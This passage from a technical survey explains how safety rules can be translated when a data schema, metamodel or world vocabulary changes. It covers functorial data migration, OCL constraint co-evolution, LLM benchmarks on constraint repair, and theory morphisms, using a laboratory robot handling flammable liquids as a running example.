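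$$\Delta_F(J)(c) = J(F(c))$$

Here $J$ is the new data and $c$ is an old table or column. If *Bottle* contained "turpentine, 95°F, burner bench", $\Delta$ would put "turpentine, 95°F" in *Sheet* and "turpentine, burner bench" in *Shelf*.

Moving data forwards is harder, because neither old table has all three columns. $\Pi$ (pi) joins the tables, keeping only pairs of rows with the same name. $\Sigma$ (sigma) takes their union, keeping every old row and adding a placeholder for each missing entry.

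| Operation | Old rows used | Name | Flashpoint | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\Pi$ | s1 and b1 | turpentine | 95°F | burner bench |
| $\Pi$ | s2 and b2 | paint thinner | 104°F | storeroom |
| $\Sigma$ | s1 | turpentine | 95°F | unknown 1 |
| $\Sigma$ | s2 | paint thinner | 104°F | unknown 2 |
| $\Sigma$ | s3 | cyclohexanone | 111°F | unknown 3 |
| $\Sigma$ | b1 | turpentine | unknown 4 | burner bench |
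| $\Sigma$ | b2 | paint thinner | unknown 5 | storeroom |
| $\Sigma$ | b3 | p-xylene | unknown 6 | burner bench |

Most people would probably want neither result and would write four rows, one for each liquid, with blanks for the place of the cyclohexanone and the flashpoint of the p-xylene. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) uses the same two constructions as reference points for filling in partial tables, and the correct completion can differ from both. The laboratory schema has no rule that two rows with the same name describe the same bottle, so $\Sigma$ doesn't combine them.

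If engineers push the old data forward with $\Pi$ and pull it back with $\Delta$, each old table returns with two rows, and the flashpoint of cyclohexanone and the sighting of p-xylene beside the burner are lost. If they use $\Sigma$ and then $\Delta$, each table returns with six rows, including a data-sheet entry for p-xylene that was not in the old data.

According to Spivak, round trips are lossless for all possible data only if $F$ is an equivalence, meaning that the two schemas can record exactly the same information. He gets an equivalence by giving each old table a column that points to the matching row of the other, and requiring that following one pointer and then the other leads back to the starting row. In the laboratory, nobody could then record the p-xylene without also giving it a row in *Sheet*.

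A pointer in one direction can be enough to make $\Sigma$ and $\Pi$ agree on a particular set of data. In an example from *Relational Foundations For Functorial Data Migration* (Spivak and Wisnesky, 2015), a column links each of three people's salaries to the right age, and $\Sigma$ and $\Pi$ then produce the same three complete rows. Engineers who plan to merge two tables can therefore avoid a difficult choice between $\Sigma$ and $\Pi$ by recording which rows belong together while they still know.

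### Moving the safety rule

Formulas travel forwards along $F$. To translate a formula $\varphi$, an engineer replaces every old table and column in it with its image under $F$. For any new data $J$,

$$\Delta_F(J) \text{ satisfies } \varphi \quad\text{if and only if}\quad J \text{ satisfies } F(\varphi)$$

This follows from the definition of $\Delta$, because looking up an old column in the pulled-back data means looking up its image in the new data. "And", "or", "not", "for every row" and "there is a row" all carry over unchanged. Engineers can test their software by checking that the old rule on pulled-back data always gives the same answer as the new rule on new data.

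The robot's old rule might be

$$\neg\exists s \in \mathit{Sheet}\;\exists b \in \mathit{Shelf}\;\big(s.\mathit{name} = b.\mathit{name} \wedge s.\mathit{flashpoint} < 100 \wedge b.\mathit{place} = \text{burner bench}\big)$$

In the translation, $s$ and $b$ both range over *Bottle*. An engineer might want to simplify this to the more natural "no bottle has a flashpoint below 100°F and stands on the burner bench". With the $\Pi$ table, both versions detect the turpentine. With the $\Sigma$ table, only the literal translation does, because the turpentine's flashpoint and place are in different rows. The simplified rule would therefore miss a violation that the old system had caught.

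Neither version detects the p-xylene. Its flashpoint is below 100°F, but neither old table records that, so the old rule missed it too. The $\Sigma$ table shows a liquid of unknown flashpoint beside the burner, which a more cautious rule could treat as a hazard, but the $\Pi$ table doesn't include the liquid at all.

More generally, $\Sigma$ keeps any violation that consists of the presence of particular rows, since every old row survives with its known entries. $\Pi$ cannot introduce a violation of this kind, but it can lose one. For example, the old data and the $\Sigma$ table both break a rule against keeping p-xylene on the burner bench, but the $\Pi$ table does not.

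The "some" and "all" translations are the same two operations with truth values in place of rows: $\Sigma_F P$ is the "some" translation of an old predicate $P$, and $\Pi_F P$ is the "all" translation. Spivak and Wisnesky connect their operations to a slogan from logic, "quantification is adjoint to substitution". For predicates, "adjoint" means that for any new predicate $Q$,

$$\Sigma_F P \Rightarrow Q \;\text{ exactly when }\; P \Rightarrow \Delta_F Q \qquad\qquad Q \Rightarrow \Pi_F P \;\text{ exactly when }\; \Delta_F Q \Rightarrow P$$

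This agrees with Doherty and Szałas's result that the new vocabulary has no tighter approximation of either kind.

Choosing the wrong operation can empty a table. If OSHA's old Classes IC and II each had a table of liquids, and $F$ sent both to a table for Category 3, $\Sigma$ would fill the new table with the liquids in either class. $\Pi$ would include only liquids in both classes, so the table would be empty because no liquid is in both. A rule against bringing Category 3 liquids near a flame would then pass every check on the table, since there would be no liquids to check.

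### Proving that the mapping is valid

All of the above requires a proof that $F$ respects the old schema's equations. According to *Informal Data Transformation Considered Harmful* (Daimler and Wisnesky, 2019), migrated data then always satisfies its constraints, so programs need not recheck it at each use. The proof can fail because an old equation is no longer true. For example, if a telephone company's new schema replaces landlines with mobiles, the equation between a phone's area code and its location no longer holds. An emergency service that chose ambulance stations by area code would want to know that before the change.

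The search for a proof may also never end. A program that lists the consequences of the new schema's equations one by one will eventually reach $F(p) = F(q)$ if it follows from them, but may run forever if it doesn't. Daimler and Wisnesky point out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an equation follows. The check always finishes for a schema without loops, which has only finitely many paths, but even a simple company database has loops, since an employee's manager is another employee.

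*Algebraic Data Integration* (Schultz and Wisnesky, 2015) describes software that uses Knuth–Bendix completion, a standard method that tries to turn the equations into one-way simplification rules. For example, if a department's secretary always works in that department, the path "department, secretary, workplace, secretary" simplifies to "department, secretary". If the method finds a complete set of rules, the program can compare any two paths by simplifying both. If it runs out of time, $F$ remains unproved, and a verifier should withhold the certificate even though $F$ may be valid.

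A valid $F$ can still produce contradictory data. Suppose *Sheet* and *Shelf* both contained flashpoints, and a pointer linked the turpentine's two rows, but the flashpoint was 95°F in one and 104°F in the other. If $F$ turns the pointer into "is the same bottle", $\Sigma$ merges the rows and makes 95 equal 104. Then "95 is below 100" and "104 is below 100" have the same truth value, so true equals false. A verifier using this data could prove the robot safe whatever the robot did.

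Schultz and Wisnesky show that $\Delta$ and $\Pi$ never introduce such contradictions, but $\Sigma$ can. They recommend checking that the data is a conservative extension of its schema, meaning that adding the data makes nothing new provable in the schema's own vocabulary. No algorithm can decide this in general either, but they provide a simple test that rejects every non-conservative extension. It also rejects some conservative ones, which is the right kind of error for a safety check.

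Schultz and Wisnesky also fix a weakness in the earliest version of the theory, which ignored what the entries meant. That version treated a table about Alice, Bob and Sue as the same as one about Amy, Bill and Susan, because it compared only the pattern of links. De Blanc's method had the same problem with the sealed drum of solvent or water. Their version requires names and numbers to stay fixed, so 95°F and 104°F cannot be swapped.

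Even then, a new schema can preserve the old constraints and still allow something dangerous. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined updates to tools that AI agents use and found 580 changes to a tool's input format that kept every old request valid, so all of them would pass a check that tested only old requests. An automatic labeller flagged 84 of these changes for adding or widening an input that affects the agent's authority. Reviewers confirmed 66 of the 84 and found 10 others that the labeller had missed.

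### Data exchange and certain answers

The older approach, called data exchange, describes the change with logical rules instead of a mapping between graphs. One rule might be "for every row of *Sheet*, there is a row of *Bottle* with the same name and flashpoint, and some place". A procedure called the chase finds rules that the new tables break and adds rows to satisfy them, with placeholders for unknown entries. Daimler and Wisnesky describe the result as broadly similar to $\Sigma$ and note that the relational theory has no separate operations corresponding to $\Delta$ and $\Pi$.

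The older approach suits the laboratory better in one respect, because it allows a rule that two *Bottle* rows with the same name are the same bottle, which path equations cannot express. The chase would then merge the six rows of the $\Sigma$ table into the four that most people would want. Schultz and Wisnesky say their theory can be extended to include such rules, but $\Pi$ may then no longer exist.

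The rule also has to be true. If the laboratory had a second bottle of turpentine in the storeroom, the chase would have to make "storeroom" equal to "burner bench" and would stop with an error. Other rules can keep the chase running forever. For example, the rule "Every bottle was filled from another bottle" makes it add a bottle, then another to fill that one, and so on.

Placeholders leave many ways to complete the data, so database theorists define a "certain answer" as one that is correct in every completion. Suppose a query on the four-row table looks for bottles that have flashpoints below 100°F and stand on the burner bench. Turpentine is a certain answer. P-xylene is only a possible answer, because its unknown flashpoint could be 100°F or higher. Certain answers are a sensible default for a sales report, but a list of hazards should also include the possible answers.

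A "never" rule poses a further difficulty because data exchange usually allows a completion to contain extra rows, and one of those could always be a flammable liquid beside the burner. The available data can therefore show that the rule is certainly broken, but not that it is certainly kept. A verifier can certify that the rule is kept only if someone guarantees that the table lists every bottle.

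PRISM, a tool from this relational tradition, rewrites old queries to fit a database's new schema. It relies on an engineer to describe each schema change with standard operators, such as splitting a table or merging two. Its developers tested it on the history of Wikipedia's database schema, which is a more convincing test than invented changes would be. The approach works best if engineers record each change as they make it, and a robot that relearned its variables overnight would not leave such a record.

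### A trial with manufacturing data

Wisnesky, Spivak and colleagues (2015) tried the theory on a supply-chain problem from NIST, the US standards agency, in a practical sequel also called *Functorial Data Migration*. A database listed what manufacturers' machines could do, such as drill small holes in metal. NIST's researchers had combined it with ontologies of materials, so that a search for machines that drill iron would also find machines listed as drilling metal.

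Wisnesky and colleagues rebuilt a simplified version in about 2,000 lines of code, of which 1,800 defined schemas and data. They did not know how to connect their language to the ontologies, so they extracted by hand which materials are kinds of other materials and which words are synonyms. The program followed the "kind of" links for up to three steps and joined the results to the database. A search for machines that could shape two kinds of stainless steel returned two rows before this change and many more afterwards.

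The trial shows that the method can handle a realistic database, but it is weak evidence that engineers need it. Wisnesky and colleagues say that SQL, the standard database language, could have done everything, though less concisely. They also found that they could often write a query in SQL-like syntax when they had no idea how to build it from $\Sigma$, $\Pi$ and $\Delta$. If the method's inventors had this trouble, most maintainers of safety specifications would too.

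The evaluation counted extra search results as success and did not measure how many were correct. Changing "drills metal" to "drills iron" applies a general permission to a particular case, which is valid only if the machine can drill *every* metal. The mapping relies on that assumption without testing it.

### An AI system that revises its own vocabulary

Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, apply $\Sigma$, which mathematicians call the left Kan extension, to AI systems that change the terms in which they do research. Their schema lists types of research product, such as protein structures and equations, and the operations that produce one from another. When a system adopts a new schema, $\Sigma$ carries the old products over. For each new type $A'$, Wang and Buehler then compute what is left:

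$$R(A') = I'(A') \setminus \mathrm{im}(\bar\rho_{A'})$$

$I'(A')$ is the set of accepted products of that type after the change, and $\mathrm{im}(\bar\rho_{A'})$ is the part that came from old products. The remainder $R(A')$ is what the system had to add.

In the main case, a program searched for a formula to predict which parts of a protein are most flexible. Its last revision multiplied a measure of each part's local softness by a measure of how much that part participates in the protein's slowest large-scale motion. The program could already compute both measures from the old data, but the old schema had no operation for multiplying them. The program accepted the new formula because the formula shortened the combined description of the model and the data by 54.3 bits.

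If no path leads from any old type to a new one, $\Sigma$ leaves the new type's table empty. Wang and Buehler treat anything that later appears there as a sign of discovery. In a safety specification, an empty table is dangerous because every "never" rule about it passes, as happened with the spray cans that had no counterpart in the old model. Two of their other requirements would transfer well: old products must still pass the acceptance test after the move, and a change must not merge two of them without leaving a record.

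This is an early demonstration. Wang and Buehler built the schemas by hand and applied $\Sigma$ after the run finished, so the mapping played no part in the program's decisions. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (2026) objects that their acceptance score uses the same data the model was fitted to, with no separate predictor to check it and no control for computing effort. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that a record of where a claim came from does not show how strong the claim may be. Similarly, a complete history of how "flammable" was translated would not show that it now covers the right liquids.

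### Meaning, time and probability

All of these methods need someone to supply the mapping or the rules. Wang and Buehler list learning a schema from data as an open problem. A proof that $F$ is valid is also weak evidence that $F$ is right. Suppose *Bottle* also had a column for boiling points, and $F$ mistakenly sent the old flashpoint column to it. The laboratory schema has no equations involving flashpoints, so $F$ would still pass the check. Turpentine boils at roughly 300°F, so the translated rule would let the robot carry it to the burner.

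An instance describes a single moment, so the theory needs an addition to handle time. Engineers can apply $\Delta$ to each moment of the robot's shift, and a rule of the form "at every moment" then translates correctly. Rules that count steps are harder to translate. If pouring was one step in the old model but is three in the new one (opening, tilting and closing), "close the bottle in the next step" requires something different in the new model. To translate such a rule, the engineers would also have to specify which new steps make up each old one.

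Probabilities are a bigger problem for $\Pi$. Spivak allows tables to hold things other than ordinary sets of rows, as long as there is a well-defined way to combine them. Suppose one old table gives a 10 percent chance that a bottle is flammable, and the other a 10 percent chance that it is beside the burner. The chance of both could be anything from 0 to 10 percent, so the tables do not determine a join. Wang and Buehler suggest representing random updates with functions that return probability distributions, but this does not specify how the two risks are related, so a cautious verifier has to assume that the chance of both is 10 percent.

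## Rewriting constraints when a software model changes

A schema mapping translates every rule at once, but someone has to write the whole mapping first. Software modellers more often work one change at a time. They have catalogued the changes that can happen to a model, worked out how each affects the rules about it, and measured how often programs rewrite those rules correctly.

In model-driven engineering, developers describe a system in a model and generate much of its code from the model. A metamodel defines the classes (kinds of object) a model may contain, the properties of each class, and the links between classes. Constraints rule out some of the combinations the metamodel allows. Developers often write them in the Object Constraint Language (OCL). According to *B-OCL* (2025), IBM introduced OCL in 1995, and it is now part of UML, the standard notation for software diagrams. In OCL,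 "every book has at least one page" is `context Book inv: self.pages > 0`, where `inv` marks an invariant, a condition that must hold in every valid model. For a robot, the metamodel corresponds to the world model's vocabulary and the invariants to the safety specification.

*A semi-automatic maintenance and co-evolution of OCL constraints with (meta)model evolution* (Khelladi, Bendraou and colleagues, 2017) notes that UML's metamodel has more than 750 constraints. UML has gone through versions from 0.8 to 2.5, according to Mesli-Kesraoui, Tibermacine and colleagues, so its maintainers have had a lot of rewriting to do. Researchers call this rewriting co-evolution.

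### Changes and their rewrites

*Systematic Co-Evolution of OCL Expressions* (Kusel, Etzlstorfer and colleagues, 2015) uses Ecore, a language for defining metamodels, to derive a complete list of the smallest possible changes to a metamodel. It calls a change "breaking" if it can stop an OCL expression from compiling.

Their repair leaves the old expression almost unchanged and adds helper functions that each rebuild one old property from the new model. When `id` becomes `name`, a helper called `id()` returns `self.name`. When a property moves to another class, the helper follows the link to that class. Together, the helpers serve as the function $a$ from new states to old ones.

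The table combines this list with examples from *Heuristic-based Recommendation for Metamodel–OCL Coevolution* (Batot, Kessentini and colleagues, 2017) and a few from the laboratory and a bank.

| Change | Example | Rewrite | Mechanical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | `trigger` becomes `event` | Replace the name | Yes |
| Move a property | An employee's `nameCategory` moves to a linked `Category` | `self.category.nameCategory` | Yes, if each employee has exactly one category |
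| Extract a class | `type` moves into a new class, `Type` | `self.type.type` | Yes, on the same condition |
| Replace a label with classes | The label `InitialState` becomes a class | Test the object's class | Yes, if the names match |
| Split a class | `Container` becomes `Bottle` and `Drum` | Apply the rule to both | Only if every old container is now one or the other |
| Many values become one | A list of phone numbers becomes a single number | Treat the number as a list of one | Yes |
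| One value becomes many | A customer may hold several accounts | "Every", "some", "total" or something else | No |
| Delete a property | Bottles lose their flashpoint | Find a substitute or drop part of the rule | No |
| Change a data type | 0 or 1 becomes true or false | Write a conversion | No, though it may be obvious |
| Add a class or property | `SprayCan` becomes a kind of `Container` | None needed to compile | Somebody should check the meaning |

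Kusel and colleagues count additions as non-breaking because no old expression can mention a new element. Old expressions therefore stay syntactically valid, but their meaning can still change. If developers make `SprayCan` a kind of `Container`, every rule about containers applies to spray cans too, and the compiler reports nothing. Similarly, if they make a bottle's flashpoint optional, `flashpoint < 100` still compiles but has no definite answer for a bottle without one.

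Even a change that looks like a renaming can require a decision about what a constraint should forbid. Batot and colleagues use a metamodel for state machines, which are diagrams of a system's states and the transitions between them. One constraint forbids two transitions to share both a starting state and a trigger. In the new version `trigger` becomes `event`, and they repair the constraint by replacing the word. They also note that the permitted number of events per transition has changed. If a transition can now have several, the repaired constraint compares whole sets of events. It would then accept two transitions from the same state, one on event A or B and the other on B or C, although both respond to B.

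### One account becomes several

Suppose a bank's metamodel gives each customer exactly one account, whose balance must not be negative:

`context Customer inv: self.account.balance >= 0`

The bank then lets customers hold any number of accounts. `self.account` now stands for a collection, and OCL cannot compare a collection of balances with zero. A developer could repair the constraint in at least three ways:

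| Meaning | New condition for each customer |
|---|---|
| Every account | `self.account->forAll(a \| a.balance >= 0)` |
| Some account | `self.account->exists(a \| a.balance >= 0)` |
| The total | `self.account.balance->sum() >= 0` |

All three compile, but they treat the following customers differently.

| Customer | Balances | Every account | Some account | The total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | £100, £50 | accepted | accepted | accepted (£150) |
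| Ben | £300, −£100 | rejected | accepted | accepted (£200) |
| Cara | £100, −£300 | rejected | accepted | rejected (−£200) |
| Dan | −£50, −£20 | rejected | rejected | rejected (−£70) |
| Eve | no accounts | accepted | rejected | accepted (£0) |

For a customer with at least one account, "every" is the strictest rule and "some" the most lenient, with "total" in between. Eve doesn't fit this order because she has no accounts, which makes "every" true and "some" false, as with the spray cans.

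The right choice depends on why the bank has the rule. If the bank wants to prevent overdrafts, it needs "every account". If it wants to limit what a customer owes overall, "total" is better, and the balances then behave like the drug dose split between two pumps. "Some account" would hardly protect the bank, since it accepts Cara. Nothing in the old constraint or either metamodel indicates the bank's purpose.

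Kusel and colleagues classify this change as one that can be repaired automatically. Their helper uses `any()`, which picks an arbitrary member of the collection. For Ben, the constraint would then pass or fail depending on which account the software picked. They acknowledge that the repair restores the syntax but does not guarantee the same behaviour. The repair loses nothing while the collection has at most one member, which makes the mistake harder to find. On the day of the change, every customer has one account, so "every", "some", "total" and `any()` all give the same result as the old rule on all the bank's data. The results can differ only after a customer opens a second account.

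The way a developer phrased the rule can also hide the need for a decision. If the original had been `context Account inv: self.balance >= 0`, it would still compile after the change and would apply to every account. A tool that looks for broken constraints would not flag it, so the bank would end up with a rule that may well be right but that nobody had deliberately chosen.

If nobody can say what the rule was for, "every account" is the cautious choice for customers who have accounts, though it rejects Ben. Asking the bank's managers about Ben is easier than asking them to read OCL. Modeling Languages, a website about software modelling, describes a method that starts from such an example. It generates weaker versions of the constraints if they wrongly forbid the case, and stronger versions if they wrongly allow it. The modeller then chooses one.

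### A property that disappears

Batot and colleagues explain why software can't recover this kind of intent. Ideally, the new constraints would accept the updated version of every model that the old ones accepted, and reject the rest. They can't do this if deleting a class makes an accepted model and a rejected one identical, just as turpentine and paint thinner become identical in a model that records only their category.

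A safety engineer can reject the combined model by default, as under the "some" translation of a hazard. Ordinary business software has no such default, because blocking legitimate customers may do as much harm as letting bad data through. Batot and colleagues conclude that developers have to state their intent, and that software should offer them several candidate rewrites.

One of the candidates their program can generate comes from "pruning". It finds the smallest true-or-false expression that contains the deleted property and replaces it with a constant: "false" if the expression is part of an "or", and "true" if it is part of an "and" or an "implies". This keeps the logical skeleton of the constraint, but what it does to the meaning depends on the wording. Suppose the laboratory robot's metamodel loses the flashpoint. Here are three equivalent ways to write the "never" rule for a single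 liquid:

| Original rule | After pruning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `not (near and flashpoint < 100)` | `not (near and true)` | No liquid may go near a flame |
| `not near or flashpoint >= 100` | `not near or false` | No liquid may go near a flame |
| `near implies flashpoint >= 100` | `near implies true` | Any liquid may go near a flame |

The first two results are safe but inconvenient, and the third removes the rule. All three would compile. An engineer can avoid the dangerous result by counting negations, as when choosing between the "some" and "all" translations, to work out whether the deleted part describes a hazard or a permission. Pruning can also make a constraint far too strict. If developers pruned the trigger from the state-machine constraint, no state could have more than one transition leaving it.

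Kusel and colleagues leave the user to handle deletions from the model and supply a template to fill in. In their example, a program that turns classes into database tables uses a `package` property that no longer exists, and the user substitutes an empty string. The program then compiles, but the table previously named "University.Person" would be named ".Person".

### Programs that suggest rewrites

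Batot and colleagues' program uses a genetic algorithm to search for rewrites. It repeatedly alters and recombines candidates, each a full set of rewritten constraints, and keeps the better ones. The program can rename elements, insert a link, replace a label test with a class test, attach a constraint to a different class, or prune it. It favours candidates with fewer syntax errors, fewer changes and less lost information, but none of these criteria measures whether a constraint still means the same thing.

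They tried it on three published cases, with 30 runs each, and compared it with a random search over the same number of candidates.

| Case | Constraints needing repair | Average found by random search | Average found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family structure | 4 | 2.25 | 3.97 |
| State machine | 5 | 1.17 | 4.53 |
| Project management | 6 | 1.83 | 4.00 |

In the project-management case, one class was split into three and its properties were divided among them. In every run, the program found the same number of repairs and failed to repair two constraints. Batot and colleagues attributed the failures to the complexity of the changes and hoped to add more kinds of alteration.

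The researchers counted a repair as correct if its text exactly matched the expected constraint. An exact match guarantees the right meaning if the expected constraint is right, but this test also rejects equivalent rewrites. A near match is little evidence that a repair is correct. One candidate differed from the expected constraint by a single letter, `events` instead of `event`, and the two names referred to different things in the metamodel.

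The averages also overstate how useful the program would be in practice, because a repair counted if it appeared anywhere in the final set, which often held more than 50 candidates. Users would see a shortlist, and its accuracy improved little beyond seven suggestions. Somebody still has to recognise the right repair, which in the bank example requires knowing the rule's purpose.

*SAC-OCL* (Khelladi, Bendraou and Gervais, 2016) describes a tool that works out which rewrites can apply to an affected constraint and lets the user choose among them. Khelladi and colleagues report that, in six case studies, the results matched the user's intent in 92 percent of cases by wording and 93 percent by meaning. Matching the user's intent is a better target than compiling or matching a reference text. But because the user helped choose the rewrites, these figures don't show how often the program would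 have been right by itself.

Kusel and colleagues propose checking meaning with patterns that specify what a program's output must or must not contain for a given input. The patterns also need rewriting after the metamodel changes, and Kusel and colleagues suggest reusing the tool that updates the existing models. But if this tool misinterprets the change, it may introduce the same mistake into both the models and the patterns used for checking.

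Updating existing models to fit a changed metamodel is a research field of its own. *Approaches to Co-Evolution of Metamodels and Models* (Hebig, Khelladi and Bendraou, 2017) surveys 31 approaches and classifies their techniques to help practitioners choose. It covers updating models, not rewriting constraints, so it gives no success rate for the latter. The updated models and the rewritten constraints still have to agree. For example, if the migration gave each bank customer a second, empty account, a constraint rewritten to check "some account" would accept every customer from the first day.

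### Language models and changed metamodels

Language models could in principle do the parts that a catalogue leaves to people, because they can read names, comments and documentation. They may also preserve more of the original comments and layout. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging LLMs to support co-evolution between definitions and instances of textual DSLs* that conventional tools can lose both when they update text files. Losing comments matters in a specification because they may be the only record of why a rule exists.

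In an early experiment, *An Empirical Study on Leveraging LLMs for Metamodels and Code Co-evolution*, Kebaili, Khelladi and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT 3.5 to repair code after changes to metamodels. They gave it the erroneous code, the metamodel changes and an explanation of how the two were related. ChatGPT correctly repaired 88.7 percent of the errors in seven projects, with rates between 75 and 100 percent, and did far better than the automatic fixes in a programming editor. Because the experiment started from errors that the metamodel changes had caused, it did not cover code that kept running with a different meaning.

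*Leveraging LLMs for Grammar Adaptation* (2026) studies grammars, the rules that define how developers write software models as text. It reports advantages for language models on complicated changes, but their consistency depended on the grammar's size and was far below 90 percent on a grammar with 291 rules.

In *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti tested ten kinds of change, including renaming, splitting and merging classes. They took ten pairs of class models and matching database schemas and applied each change by hand to both the class model and the schema. They then gave a language model only the changed schema and one worked example, and asked it to produce the matching class model and turn that back into a schema. They checked that each file loaded, compared it line by line with the expected one,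 and looked for the intended change.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-Next all handled small edits reliably but struggled when a change reorganised the structure. GPT-5 often recognised the change but failed to update the rest of the file to match. DeepSeek V3 often kept the intended meaning but sometimes produced files that would not load.

The score for the intermediate class model is more lenient than it looks, because missing the change altogether incurs a fixed penalty equal to two wrong lines, or one percentage point in a 200-line file. At the end of the round trip, a missed change scores zero, which is more appropriate. The models were instructed to leave a file incomplete rather than guess, and to flag doubtful elements in comments. That is sensible, but a specification with a missing prohibition still loads, so somebody would have to read the comments to catch the omission.

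The most informative results on OCL itself come from *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?* (Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, class diagrams and 115 requirements in English, and asked for the matching constraints. Developers would face the same task if they regenerated their constraints after a change to the software model instead of updating the old ones. The researchers grouped the results by the longest chain of links that the reference constraint had to follow.

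| Links in the longest chain | Correct constraints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 277 of 360 (76.9%) |
| 1 | 777 of 1,080 (71.9%) |
| 2 | 227 of 486 (46.7%) |
| 3 | 8 of 126 (6.3%) |

The decline appeared in every model. The last row covers few constraints, so its exact figure may not mean much, but the trend matters for co-evolution because extracting a class adds a link to every path to the moved properties. A conventional tool inserts that link mechanically, so it seems unwise to regenerate a constraint from English when a catalogue already has an exact rewrite for it. Newer language models would probably do better than these six, though these results can't be used to estimate by how much.

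A typical error was to follow a link that was not in the diagram. For the requirement that only department managers may work less than five hours on a project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a plausible constraint that started from the work record and followed a nonexistent link called `employee`. Other constraints misused OCL or included invented content, and some were valid OCL with the wrong meaning. Asking the models to write out the diagram's connections first helped only partly.

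Attarwala and colleagues tested each constraint's meaning as well as its syntax. It had to compile, then accept a hand-made example that met the requirement and reject one that broke it. They designed some of the examples to expose common mistakes, which is essential when each constraint has only two. If the bank tested its new rule with Ann as the good example and Dan as the bad one, "every account", "some account" and "the total" would all pass. If it used Ben instead of Dan, only "every account" would pass.

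## Proving that a translated specification keeps its logical content

Test cases such as Ben's overdrawn account can expose a wrong translation, but a translation that passes them may still be wrong elsewhere. A proof can cover every case if engineers first write down what the old terms had to satisfy. This gives them a theory, which consists of a vocabulary and axioms, the statements assumed without proof. Its theorems are all the statements that follow from the axioms. Engineers then check a translation by proving a list of statements called proof obligations.

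### Turning a translation into obligations

A theory morphism is a translation of one theory's terms into another's under which every axiom of the first becomes a theorem of the second. Suppose the old laboratory theory had two axioms, with $F$ for "flammable" and $C$ for "combustible":

$$\forall x\;\neg\big(F(x)\wedge C(x)\big) \qquad\qquad \forall x\;\big(F(x)\vee C(x)\big)$$

OSHA's old rule divided liquids into flammable ($F$) and combustible ($C$) at a flashpoint of 100°F, so two axioms were true: no liquid is both, and every liquid is one or the other. To test a translation, an engineer substitutes the new expressions for $F$ and $C$ in each axiom and tries to prove the result from the new theory. In that theory, every liquid has one flashpoint and belongs to at most one of Categories 1 to 4.

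| "Flammable" becomes | "Combustible" becomes | No liquid is both | Every liquid is one or the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashpoint below 100°F | Flashpoint 100°F or above | proved | proved |
| Categories 1 to 3 | Category 3, Category 4 or none | fails for Category 3 | proved |
| Categories 1 and 2 | Category 4 or none | proved | fails for Category 3 |
| Categories 1 and 2 | Category 3, Category 4 or none | proved | proved |
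| No liquid | Every liquid | proved | proved |

If the translation of each term includes everything the term might have covered before, Category 3 liquids count as both flammable and combustible. If it includes only what the term certainly covered, they count as neither. Both failures occur because the old boundary between the terms runs through Category 3. A "never" rule can still safely use the broader translation, but any old argument that relied on the broken axiom needs to be rechecked.

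The last two translations in the table are valid theory morphisms, but both are dangerous. One lets the robot carry turpentine to a burner. The other makes "flammable" true of nothing, so the "never" rule holds whatever the robot does. Both pass because the two axioms barely constrain which liquids are flammable. The engineer could add "turpentine is flammable" and "paint thinner is combustible" as axioms. Turpentine (flashpoint 95°F) and paint thinner (104°F) are both in Category 3, so every translation that uses only categories would then fail at least one obligation. A cut-off of 97°F would still pass, because the axioms only require the boundary to lie between the two flashpoints.

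A failed proof obligation can also expose states that the old model lacked. *Theory Interpretations*, a NASA tutorial by Muñoz, translates a machine's three states (idle, waiting and running) into the numbers 0, 1 and 2. One obligation is to prove that anything true of 0, 1 and 2 is true of every state. This is easy if the new type contains only those three numbers. If it contains all the natural numbers, the obligation is unprovable, because a machine in state 3 is not idle, waiting or running. A rule that listed what to do in each of the three old states would give no instruction for state 3.

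### Truth under a change of notation

Safety rules use more than one logic. Some need "at every moment" and others need probabilities, and it would be tedious to work out the theory of translation again for each. Goguen and Burstall (1992), in *Institutions*, therefore describe what any logic must provide for translation to work. An institution has vocabularies, sentences in each vocabulary, models (the situations that the sentences describe), and a relation $\models$ between each model and the sentences it satisfies. A change of vocabulary $\sigma$ translates sentences forwards, from old to new, and models backwards, as the database mapping did with rules and data. The satisfaction condition requires the two directions to agree:

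$$m' \models \sigma(e) \quad\text{if and only if}\quad \sigma^{*}(m') \models e$$

Goguen and Burstall's slogan "Truth is invariant under change of notation" means that the translation of an old sentence $e$ is true in a new model $m'$ exactly when $e$ is true in $\sigma^{*}(m')$, which is $m'$ described in the old terms.

Because of this condition, engineers need to prove only the translated axioms, not the translation of every old theorem, and even a small theory has infinitely many theorems. Suppose the new theory proves every translated axiom, and let $m'$ be any situation it allows. The translated axioms are true of $m'$, so by the condition the original axioms are true of its old description, and so is every old theorem $e$. By the condition again, $\sigma(e)$ is true of $m'$.

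Goguen and Burstall warn that proving the condition for a given logic can take some effort. The condition fails if the translation leaves "in the next step" unchanged when pouring a liquid now takes three steps instead of one. Their version also treats satisfaction as yes-or-no, whereas the specifications of Dalrymple and colleagues return a score between 0 and 1. Goguen and Burstall mention Mayoh's proposal, made for database queries, to let satisfaction take other values. A natural condition for scores would be that the translated specification gives each new model the same score as the original specification gives that model when it is described in the old variables.

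The guarantee also holds in only one direction, because a translation preserves old theorems but can create new ones. If Class IC and Class II both become Category 3, the false statement "every Class II liquid is in Class IC" becomes the trivially true statement "every Category 3 liquid is in Category 3". Goguen and Burstall note that some translations have this effect.

### Adding old terms without changing the new model

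Engineers can avoid collapsing old terms in this way by keeping them alongside the new ones and adding bridging axioms, which state how the two vocabularies relate. But these axioms might also change what the new model implies about its own terms.

An enlarged theory $T'$ is a conservative extension of $T$ if it proves nothing new in $T$'s vocabulary. In symbols, for every sentence $e$ in that vocabulary,

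$$T' \vdash e \;\Rightarrow\; T \vdash e$$

A stricter definition, stated in terms of models, requires that every model of $T$ can be turned into a model of $T'$ just by choosing extensions for the added terms. This implies the proof-based version. If $T$ does not prove $e$, then $e$ is false in some model of $T$. Choosing extensions for the added terms turns that model into a model of $T'$ in which $e$ is still false, so $T'$ does not prove $e$ either.

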